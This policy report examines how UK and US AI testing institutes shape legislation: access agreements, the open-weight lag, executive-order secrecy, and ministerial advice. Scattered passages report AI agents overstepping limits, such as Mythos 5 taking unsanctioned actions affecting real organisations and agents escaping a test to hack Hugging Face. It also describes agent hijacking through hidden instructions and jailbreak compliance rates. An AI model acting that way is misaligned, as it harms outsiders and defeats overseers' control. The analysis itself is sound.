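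Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous cyber ability on the day of its release, and the government immediately starts work on a rule that takes effect 18 months later. If an open-weight equivalent arrives 4 to 7 months after the closed model, people will be able to download it for 11 to 14 months before the rule takes effect. For example, a rule prompted by Opus 4.6 in February 2026 would take effect in August 2027, 14 months after the release of GLM-5.2.

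The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The rule takes 18 months. This is an illustrative figure, and a government with suitable powers already in law could act much faster.
- The clock starts when the closed model comes out. Testing before release would gain the government some time, and a slow journey from the testers to a minister would lose some.
- The gap stays about the same, and somebody does release the weights.
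- Similar scores mean similar danger. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the scores cover only cyber attacks. The institute also made no special effort at elicitation with the open-weight models, so the real gap may be slightly shorter.
- The rule cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

The assumption about the gap looked doubtful in July. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances that spring, and the institute warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint test by the UK institute and the US centre of Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was about to release the weights. Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's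 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

When the frontier is moving this fast, a model can trail by that wide a margin in ability and still be only a few months behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) found that Moonshot's next model, whose weights were released in November, performed about as well on three new networks as a closed model from June. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a separate estimate using an index from the research group Epoch AI.

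| Estimate of the gap | Gap | Time an open-weight equivalent is available before an 18-month rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | 8 to 12 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 11 to 14 months |
| Barry, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | 11 to 12 months |
| AISI, December 2026, one pair of models | About 5 months | About 13 months |

On every estimate, the open-weight model is released at least eight months before the rule takes effect. The rule might still be worthwhile, because it would apply to later and more capable models. But to have a rule in force before an ability becomes freely available, a government has to pass it before tests find that ability, and let a test result trigger the duties. Otherwise, the few months between the test result and the open-weight release mainly help defenders, who can use them to repair their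 systems.

### Findings firm enough for a rule

How strong the evidence for a rule needs to be depends on what the rule demands. Legislators can reasonably accept weaker evidence for requiring a company to test its models and report the results than for banning a product, because testing and reporting are much less of a burden. How much evidence they should require for stronger measures is partly a political question.

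The findings about safeguards are probably the strongest. The institute defeated the safeguards of every system it tested, and this task closely resembles what a rule would regulate. This is good evidence for requiring developers to let outsiders attack their safeguards before release and to fix the weaknesses found. It is weaker evidence about how much harm would follow, since an answer the safeguards were meant to block may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

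The Zero Energy result and the virus-protocol study are also firm enough to support a duty to test models for the abilities involved and to protect models that have them. In both cases the models succeeded, and the testers compared them with a relevant baseline, either an earlier model or people using the internet. Neither result could justify a rule based on an estimate of how many attacks will happen.

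Tests of several models by two organisations put the open-weight gap at well under a year, which is reliable as a rough estimate. The exact number of months has changed too much to write into a statute, and the doubling times have changed even more. Both figures are good reasons to warn defenders and to test again soon.

When a model fails a test, or a search finds no sandbagging, the result justifies only more testing. A legislator may still want to use these results, for example to spare the developers of weak models the cost of strong safeguards. Any such exemption should have an expiry date, and should end early if anyone gets the model to do what it failed to do in the test.

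## Who can withhold models and results

Legislators may never hear about a model's dangerous ability if testers cannot access the model or nobody publishes their findings. Both happened in 2026, when Anthropic launched a model without letting the UK institute test it first and the US centre stopped publishing its research.

### What developers agree to share

The UK institute gets early access to models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Narayan, the AI minister, told Sandle of Reuters in August 2026 that the institute had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from a Western company. He said the United States was the only other country with such access.

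The US centre works similarly. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both are memoranda of understanding, which record what each side intends to do but usually can't be enforced in court.

Developers can give government testers much more than early use of a model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions that the public never sees, and internal security information. By Anthropic's account, the researchers also worked with early safeguards, including data from the classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers),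 and tried to get around them. Anthropic changed its defences based on what they found. Testers who get a model after its launch can still find the same weaknesses, but by then people are already using it.

The companies have gradually accepted more publicity about the results. When the British institute released its first results in May 2024, the government did not name the models, according to Newsio's *Britain expands AI safety institute to San Francisco* (2024). That November, the British and American institutes published a joint pre-release evaluation of a named model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the British institute still lists on its website. By August 2026, the British institute was willing to publish a report that embarrassed Anthropic. The report disclosed that the company's Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations, in nine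 of 43 test runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

A company can legally refuse to give an institute without regulatory powers access to its models. The institute can complain, privately or in public, but if it complains too loudly, the company might withhold its next model too.

### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, four weeks after that report. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, citing the Financial Times, that the company had never before bypassed the British institute. Anthropic said only a set of US organisations could use the model and it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including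 Anthropic". OpenAI let the institute test its Astra model the same week.

The evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute for its August report is weak, although the timing might suggest it. In October, Anthropic published its own investigation of the incident alongside an independent one from the institute, and companies do not usually publish alongside a body they have fallen out with. Caution is another possible reason, since Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident while it tightened its controls.

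The most likely reason is pressure from the US government. In June it temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in effect barring foreign users, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

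A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that the developers were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with the summer's events, since the institute had tested Mythos 5 while Anthropic was restricting it to selected US organisations. American officials may have finished with that model first.

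The companies had released more models by the time of the Politico report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. It is unclear which of them British testers did not examine, because OpenAI declined to comment on the request.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again share models with Britain before release. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about this, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access was restored after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The disruption lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

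OpenAI has helped the institute since then. The institute's 1 December report on GPT-6.2 Astra describes tests with the model's cyber safeguards turned off, which normally requires the developer's cooperation. This doesn't show that OpenAI gave the institute the model before releasing it.

### Has voluntary access worked?

Until September the voluntary system had a good record. The institute had found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and at least one developer had changed its safeguards as a result. Companies have their own reasons to cooperate, since they get expert testing at public expense and would rather fix a flaw before launch than have it made public afterwards.

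However, this record is partly a selection effect, because it covers only models the institute received, and nobody can count the flaws in the rest. A developer has most reason to withhold a model when it expects an embarrassing result or is in a hurry to launch.

The events of September also showed that the companies' goodwill is not enough to guarantee British access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI may have been happy to let British staff test their models, but they operate under American law and need good relations with the American government. A request from one White House office could interrupt the work of the best-funded testing institute in the world. Some British MPs want a legal right of access, but that alone would not settle which government an American company obeys when the two disagree.

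Narayan had told Sandle in August that Britain would look at regulation if voluntary testing was no longer enough to protect the public. A few weeks without early access seems like the sort of event he had in mind, but the White House gave way so quickly that British ministers did not have to decide.

### The US centre stops publishing

In the United States, the testers could get the models, but the public could no longer see the results. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026, in a story carried by ABC News, that the US centre had stopped publishing its research. Congress had started asking in August why the centre's reports on the safety of certain AI systems had suddenly stopped. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had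 commissioned from his science advisers.

Work on testing methods does reach the public. For example, NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift is still open for comment. That may be enough for people who write technical standards, but a member of Congress deciding whether to regulate needs to know what the models did in testing.

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

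Meanwhile the White House has taken a larger role in running the centre. Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage it: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. It also reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, anonymously, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

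Cairncross's office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute. For part of the autumn, the office was therefore helping to manage the American testers while restricting what the British testers could test.

Critics told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House might politicise decisions on subjects from cyber security to biological weapons. They also feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The AP did not report any case of this. But if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered its findings, so the lack of known cases is not very reassuring.

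Others argue that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because a small office inside a standards agency is easy to ignore, and findings that reach the president's advisers directly might lead to action within days. By November, however, the centre's allocation had not risen, although OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

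The UK institute's record suggests that an institute can be close to the head of government and still publish. It has continued to publish results, including unfavourable ones about American companies, since ministers announced its move to the Cabinet Office. But it publishes by choice, and a future government could probably silence it about as easily as the Trump administration silenced the US centre.

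### Executive Order 14409

Some of the American secrecy is deliberate policy. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a classified process for assessing how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) explains how the process works.

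A small group of national security officials builds classified benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and sets a classified threshold. A model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model", a term with no public definition. Officials then ask the developer to let the government use the model for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it. After that, the developer can give early access to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can prepare their defences. The government has published no criteria for choosing these partners.

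The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, both sets the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. The Federation objects that nobody outside the agency can catch mistakes. If the benchmarks were too easy or badly designed, the director would be best placed to notice, but would also have approved them.

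The Federation suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, to check the standards. Their staff can work with classified material and do not depend on money from the developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would probably make the assessments more accurate, with a modest delay, but no more public, because the centres would have to keep the same secrets. The Federation does want NIST to publish criteria, but only for choosing trusted partners.

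Thirty days is long enough for a thorough evaluation, but a foreign institute may have to wait until American agencies finish testing. If those agencies use all 30 days and the developer launches straight afterwards, the institute gets no time with the model before release. The White House asked for this order of testing in September, and Britain would face the same problem if the White House asked for it again.

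### A framework that few people have read

The order also required a voluntary framework setting out how companies and the government would work together. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework is unclassified, although the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

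Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that most developers of open-weight models had not seen the framework. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling for its publication at the time. The framework applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). That is a large gap, because open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks. An ability that triggers 30 days of government scrutiny for a closed model could appear later the same year in a model that anyone can download, without any review under the framework.

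Hale (2026) reported on 3 September, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that the campaign group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies to obtain the framework. A week later, CBS News found the White House had still not released it. The government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, which the group shared with the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) judged that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". No full version appears to have come out since. In October, the Federation of American Scientists still had no public definition of a covered model to work from.

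Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. But companies know that the government has other powers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Anthropic revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of a Commerce Department directive. OpenAI then limited the release of its next model at the administration's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". A developer may well decide that volunteering for a review is safer than refusing one.

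### What a secret finding can still do

There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Developers could game a published benchmark, and criminals could use a detailed account of a successful attack. But the UK institute's December report on the Zero Energy network shows that a government can publish a test's result and still protect the details. The report gave the outcome and the test conditions without including instructions for such an attack.

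A secret finding can still guide officials who already have legal powers. They can warn a power company, delay the government's own use of a model, or restrict exports. The Commerce Department acted in June because of concerns that people could bypass the models' safeguards. The public does not know whether the US centre's tests prompted those concerns, but a classified test result could support the same kind of directive, which could be issued much faster than Congress could pass a law.

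A secret finding is hard to turn into a lasting rule. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but they cannot repeat them in a debate or use them to answer a lobbyist who says the danger is exaggerated. They could pass a law that lets the NSA set the threshold, but they would be asking voters and companies to accept a limit that nobody outside government can examine. American agencies must normally publish the evidence behind a proposed regulation so that the public can comment on it.

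Classified evidence is also hard to use in court. A judge can sometimes read it in private, but a company challenging a restriction cannot properly answer evidence it has not seen. Such evidence is even harder for foreign regulators to use. An intelligence agency might share a finding with an ally, but the EU AI Office could hardly fine a developer based on an American test it was not allowed to describe.

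Published British results also matter to American legislators because, while the US centre is not publishing its own, the UK institute is one of the few government bodies whose tests of American models they can read and quote. Withholding a model from the UK institute therefore also keeps information from Congress. When Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic reported that the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulation, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. There was no British pre-release test and no published American one, so legislators in both countries had to rely on Anthropic's own figures.

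## Findings as advice to ministers and legislators

A testing institute can brief a minister in private, publish a report, or give evidence to a legislature. These are the most direct ways for its test results to influence law, because no standards body or regulator has to act in between.

A private briefing is the quickest way to give ministers a finding, and it can include secret details. But a minister can ignore it with little political risk, because nobody outside government knows about it. A published report lets opposition parties, journalists and foreign governments ask what the minister is going to do, though the testers have to leave out anything that would help an attacker. Evidence to a legislature puts the finding on the record before people who can vote on a law. In Britain, the institute's staff would give that evidence on behalf of ministers, so they could describe a danger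 but not press for a law.

At the end of November 2026, a warning from the UK institute reached politicians in all three ways within about a day.

### The letter to the prime minister

On Friday 27 November, attackers hit the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Two days later the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham. Extracts appear in Self (2026), in *Burnham*, and in a transcript published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors made four main claims:

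- AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development.
- If nothing changes, AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The directors believed this but remained "highly uncertain".
- Current safety techniques have significant limitations, and no reliable evidence shows that they will be good enough for much more capable systems.
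- Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may only appear once the acceleration has begun.

They were also highly uncertain whether AI could ever build more capable AI without human involvement (recursive self-improvement). Burnham and the press quoted no recommendation for a law or any other specific measure.

The letter seems to have relied more on expert judgement than on the institute's own tests. The institute measures how fast models are improving at cyber attacks, and *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's view that the strongest models released since February are improving even faster than it estimated in February. But testing a finished model cannot show how much AI helped to build it. To find that out, the institute needs information from the developers or from someone they have given access.

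On Monday 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the House of Commons' other committees and questions the prime minister. He read out two passages from the letter, including both statements of uncertainty. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and proposed four "guardrails" for an agreement among the G20, a group of major economies that Britain would lead in 2027:

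1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks. Burnham suggested that some might work inside the companies.
4. AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The government published the letter that afternoon, ten minutes after its press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

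The claim about recursive self-improvement became stronger as other people repeated it. In Byrne's transcript, Burnham reads the directors' words and then comments that the prospect appears to have "come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters attributed that phrase to the institute in a story carried as *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anyone who read only the news story would think the institute had been more confident than it was.

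### Did the letter cause the announcement?

Politicians often cite experts to support decisions they have already made, so Burnham's use of the letter is weak evidence that it changed his mind. A claim of influence is stronger if the advice came before the decision, the decision contains something only the advice could have supplied, and the decision would probably not have happened without it.

The timing makes it less likely that the letter prompted Burnham's plans. The letter reached him on Sunday, and by Monday afternoon he had a cabinet committee, four principles and a plan for the G20, which would take any government more than a day to prepare. He had already spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday, and he told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before making the statement. His office probably knew the letter was coming.

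The institute may still have influenced him before the letter. Its vice-chair advises his AI taskforce, and its staff could have made the same points to him in private weeks earlier. Drafts of Monday's statement from before the weekend would help to settle this, but the government has not published any.

The content of the four guardrails is not evidence that the letter influenced them either. The quoted passages describe a danger but propose no remedies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had included independent checks and incident reporting in a list of gaps it published on 18 November. Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that the principles echoed its report. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the principles and the report do overlap.

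There were also plenty of other reasons for a prime minister to talk about AI that autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents escape the limits of a test and hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | Doubts about voluntary commitments |
| 11 September | More than 70 MPs and peers ask Burnham to ban superintelligence and seek an international agreement | Pressure to use the G20 |
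| September | Burnham promises to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 | The G20 plan |
| 12 October | Ministers announce work on AI incidents and loss of control | The domestic measures |
| 5 November | The evaluator METR publishes evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | The focus on recursive self-improvement |
| 27 November | Attack on the Department for Work and Pensions | The urgency, and the reviews of cyber defences |
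| 28 November | Burnham speaks to Amodei and Hassabis | The belief that even the companies wanted guardrails |
| 29 November | The institute's directors write to Burnham | The passages he read out |

The agent incidents had worried MPs for months. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the Hugging Face attack. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. Breese (2026) writes in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October there were also reports of agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

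The lobbying by MPs and peers probably mattered more for directing attention to the G20 than for requesting legislation. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They wanted Burnham to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel and to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The government rejected the bill. Burnham did take up the G20 suggestion, although he may have intended to anyway.

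METR's report is the best alternative explanation for the focus on recursive self-improvement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) summarises the report's estimate that Anthropic's models made two years of progress, at the previous rate, in one year, with AI assistance accounting for about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio is sceptical, partly because Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. Whether or not the estimate is right, it was public more than three weeks before the directors wrote their letter. Byrne raised the redactions with Burnham at the hearing.

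Burnham said the intervention came from the institute and from his conversations with the companies and other leaders. This is probably about right. Without the letter, he would almost certainly still have made AI a priority for the G20, and he would have had to say something about the attack.

The institute gave Burnham a source to cite that would have been hard to replace. A prime minister who warns that people could lose control of AI needs to cite someone. The heads of AI companies have a commercial interest in how governments see their products, and MPs do not have their own laboratories. The institute is part of the government, tests the models itself, and sells nothing. The letter therefore probably made his statement stronger and easier to defend, and may have affected its timing.

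### A new agenda without a new law

A government changes its agenda when ministers give a subject more time, money or diplomatic effort, and changes the law when it requires somebody to do something that was previously optional. The events of 30 November clearly changed the agenda, but by early December they had not led to any binding rule on the developers of frontier models.

The closest thing to a legal change was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed. The bill would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The amendment would commit the government to reviewing whether the rules should also cover its own services, but would not require AI companies to do anything.

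Even this work on the bill had begun before the letter. Ministers said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published on 12 October, that they would explore strengthening the bill to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight, and look at how organisations could report near misses. The Budget had also come before the letter, and put another £500 million into a group of projects that included testing frontier AI and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

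Each government would still have to legislate to make the four guardrails law, because G20 agreements do not bind their members. Burnham's principles leave out the two strongest items on the Commons committee's list, a statutory right of access to models and a power to stop them. On the third guardrail, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, help they could already accept or refuse.

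Ministers had been sending mixed signals about legislation. Breese reports that Narayan, the AI minister, told an audience at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer Breese quotes thought this was an overstatement, because a developer who copies unlicensed material risks being sued by its owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. By 12 October Narayan was saying that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

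*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that two days after Burnham's statement, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of attacks. Such advice is quick and easy to give, and ministers had responded similarly to an earlier finding. In *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), two of them wrote to business leaders on 15 April about the growing danger of AI-assisted attacks. The official announcement, reproduced in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (Wired-Gov, 2026), cited the institute's recent analysis of Anthropic's Mythos.

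The April case is a better example of influence in one respect, because the ministers' action closely matched the institute's finding. The institute had tested a model's ability to attack networks, and ministers wrote to companies telling them to prepare for such attacks. But Anthropic had announced the model's abilities itself, so ministers might have written a similar letter without the institute.

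### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The US centre, then called CAISI, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The centre ran DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own servers.

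The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. The centre also found that one American model performed similarly to DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.

In its security tests, the centre tried "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow such instructions. When the centre used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives that the centre considered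 misleading.

*The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), by Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, objected that the centre's evaluation had found no back door, spyware or theft of data, and that officials were presenting ordinary weaknesses as a national security threat. This is a fair criticism of the presentation, since Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But agents built on a model can be easy to hijack even if its developer planted no back door, and a business choosing between models would want to know which ones are more vulnerable.

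The jailbreaking figures are more useful to a business that wants to offer the public a chatbot than to someone assessing the threat from determined attackers, who can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals.

It is difficult to trace any new rule to the evaluation. In December 2025, within three months of the evaluation, Congress passed a defence act requiring the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. But members of Congress had introduced a bill in February to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and several states and federal agencies had already imposed bans. Most of these decisions were about Chinese access to data, which the evaluation did not test. The White House had also asked for evaluations of Chinese models in its July 2025 Action Plan. The centre supplied evidence for a policy that politicians already supported, which may have made the policy easier to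 keep.

### The International AI Safety Report

The UK institute also reaches legislators through the International AI Safety Report, for which it provides the secretariat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and around 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

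The experts review published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the available safeguards work. They say where researchers disagree but do not recommend policies. This makes it easier for governments with different views on regulation to support the report, and legislators can cite it without endorsing anyone's programme. However, ministers can also accept all its findings without acting on them.

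In Britain, the technology secretary Peter Kyle cited the report in a 2025 letter that he placed in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. According to Kyle, the report had warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He used this warning to explain the institute's work, but did not follow it with a law on frontier models.

California is a better example of legislators using the report. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of experts to advise the state. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, drew on the international report for its account of the risks and recommended more transparency from developers. State senator Scott Wiener used the group's recommendations in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish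 their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

The international report summarized the evidence, and a second group of experts turned that evidence into recommendations that informed a binding rule. The report's own contribution was probably modest, because the Californian experts used many other sources and Wiener had wanted to regulate frontier models before the report existed.

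### What makes ministers act on advice

Burnham was unusually ready to listen. He was about to lead the G20, had already promised to make AI its main subject, and needed something to propose. A minister in that position is looking for evidence, whereas one who has decided against a law can politely ignore a letter from the same experts. An institute can do little about how receptive a minister is, apart from making sure that several ministers and some members of the opposition understand its work.

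Timing also affects how ministers respond to findings. In December 2025 the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, but no prime minister made a statement to Parliament about it. The warning of November 2026 came two days after an attack that had disrupted a government department. Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Institutes benefit from having their findings ready before such an event, because ministers make many of their decisions in the week after it.

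Ministers also need a claim they can repeat in one sentence. "Twelve times more likely" is easy to remember, but it leaves out which models the centre compared and that the attacks were simulated. De Zoete and Burnikell put their uncertainty in the sentence they most wanted Burnham to quote, so he read out both the warning and the uncertainty. Other testers could do the same, since a minister giving a speech is unlikely to include a caveat from a separate paragraph.

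The directors' last claim, that clear evidence of runaway progress may appear only after the progress has begun, makes good timing harder. If they are right, a minister who waits for a firm finding could receive it too late to pass a law. The institute would then have to persuade ministers to act on a warning that its own authors call highly uncertain.

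## Findings that become standards cited in law

A minister can ignore a letter from an institute more easily than a company with a legal duty to follow good practice can ignore a standard that describes it. Standards can also be improved without passing a new law each time. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) thought the institutes were well suited to helping write standards because they combine technical staff with government authority and already cooperate across borders.

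### From a test method to a legal duty

A technical text usually gains legal force in four steps.

1. Someone tries a method. The UK institute wrote its own tools for running evaluations, and AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted them, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Results from testers who use the same tools are easier to compare, whether or not a committee has approved the tools.
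2. Experts write the method up as best practice. In July 2026 the institutes' international network, which has ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the contents: how to choose benchmarks that fit the question, make results comparable, improve elicitation in rounds and keep proper logs. The guidance builds on a NIST document about benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2.
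3. A standards body adopts it. For AI the best-established one is a joint committee of two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National delegations on it have equal votes.
4. Someone with legal authority relies on it. This can be a legislature, a regulator, a large customer or a court.

Customers and courts can act without a new statute, though they get less attention than legislatures. The Pentagon contractually requires many of its suppliers to follow a NIST security guide, Special Publication 800-171. RAND studied American security compliance regimes for lessons on protecting frontier AI and warned that very strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms.

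Courts can hold a company to a practice that most of its industry has not adopted. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A judge in a future case about an AI accident could similarly treat a published best-practice guide as evidence that a precaution was available, even if the guide was voluntary.

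A text can also enter law without going through a standards body. In September 2023 AI companies began to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a developer will test for severe dangers and respond to any it finds. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged them to publish such policies before the Bletchley summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that sixteen companies promised to publish them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By the end of September 2025 California had made these frameworks compulsory for large developers, and the EU had made them central to its code of practice.

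That took about two years, which is very fast for technical text, but the testing institutes seem to have played only a small part. Companies wrote the first frameworks, and governments spread the idea at summits.

### Four legal devices

*Incorporation by reference* means that a law names an outside document and makes it compulsory, as if legislators had copied it into the statute. In 2008 the US Congress did this with ASTM F963, a voluntary toy safety standard, and American toymakers have had to follow it since.

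Under a *presumption of conformity*, regulators assume that a company following a recognised standard has met the law's general requirements, unless there is evidence that it has not. A toymaker selling in the EU can follow the European standard EN 71, or prove in some other way that its toys are safe.

A *safe harbour* protects a company from a penalty or lawsuit if it has followed a certain practice, but does not require it to do so. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework.

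A "state of the art" clause sets a requirement without naming a specific document. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, requires companies to choose security measures "taking into account the state of the art", and a regulator or court later decides what the state of the art was at the time.

Under the first three devices, a company knows in advance what will satisfy the law, and whoever writes the document has considerable power. A "state of the art" clause is vaguer, but it is the easiest for a testing institute to influence, because a regulator can start asking companies about a better method as soon as the institute publishes it.

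### The EU code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act combines two of these devices. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, to evaluate those models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A developer that follows an official European standard also gets a presumption of conformity.

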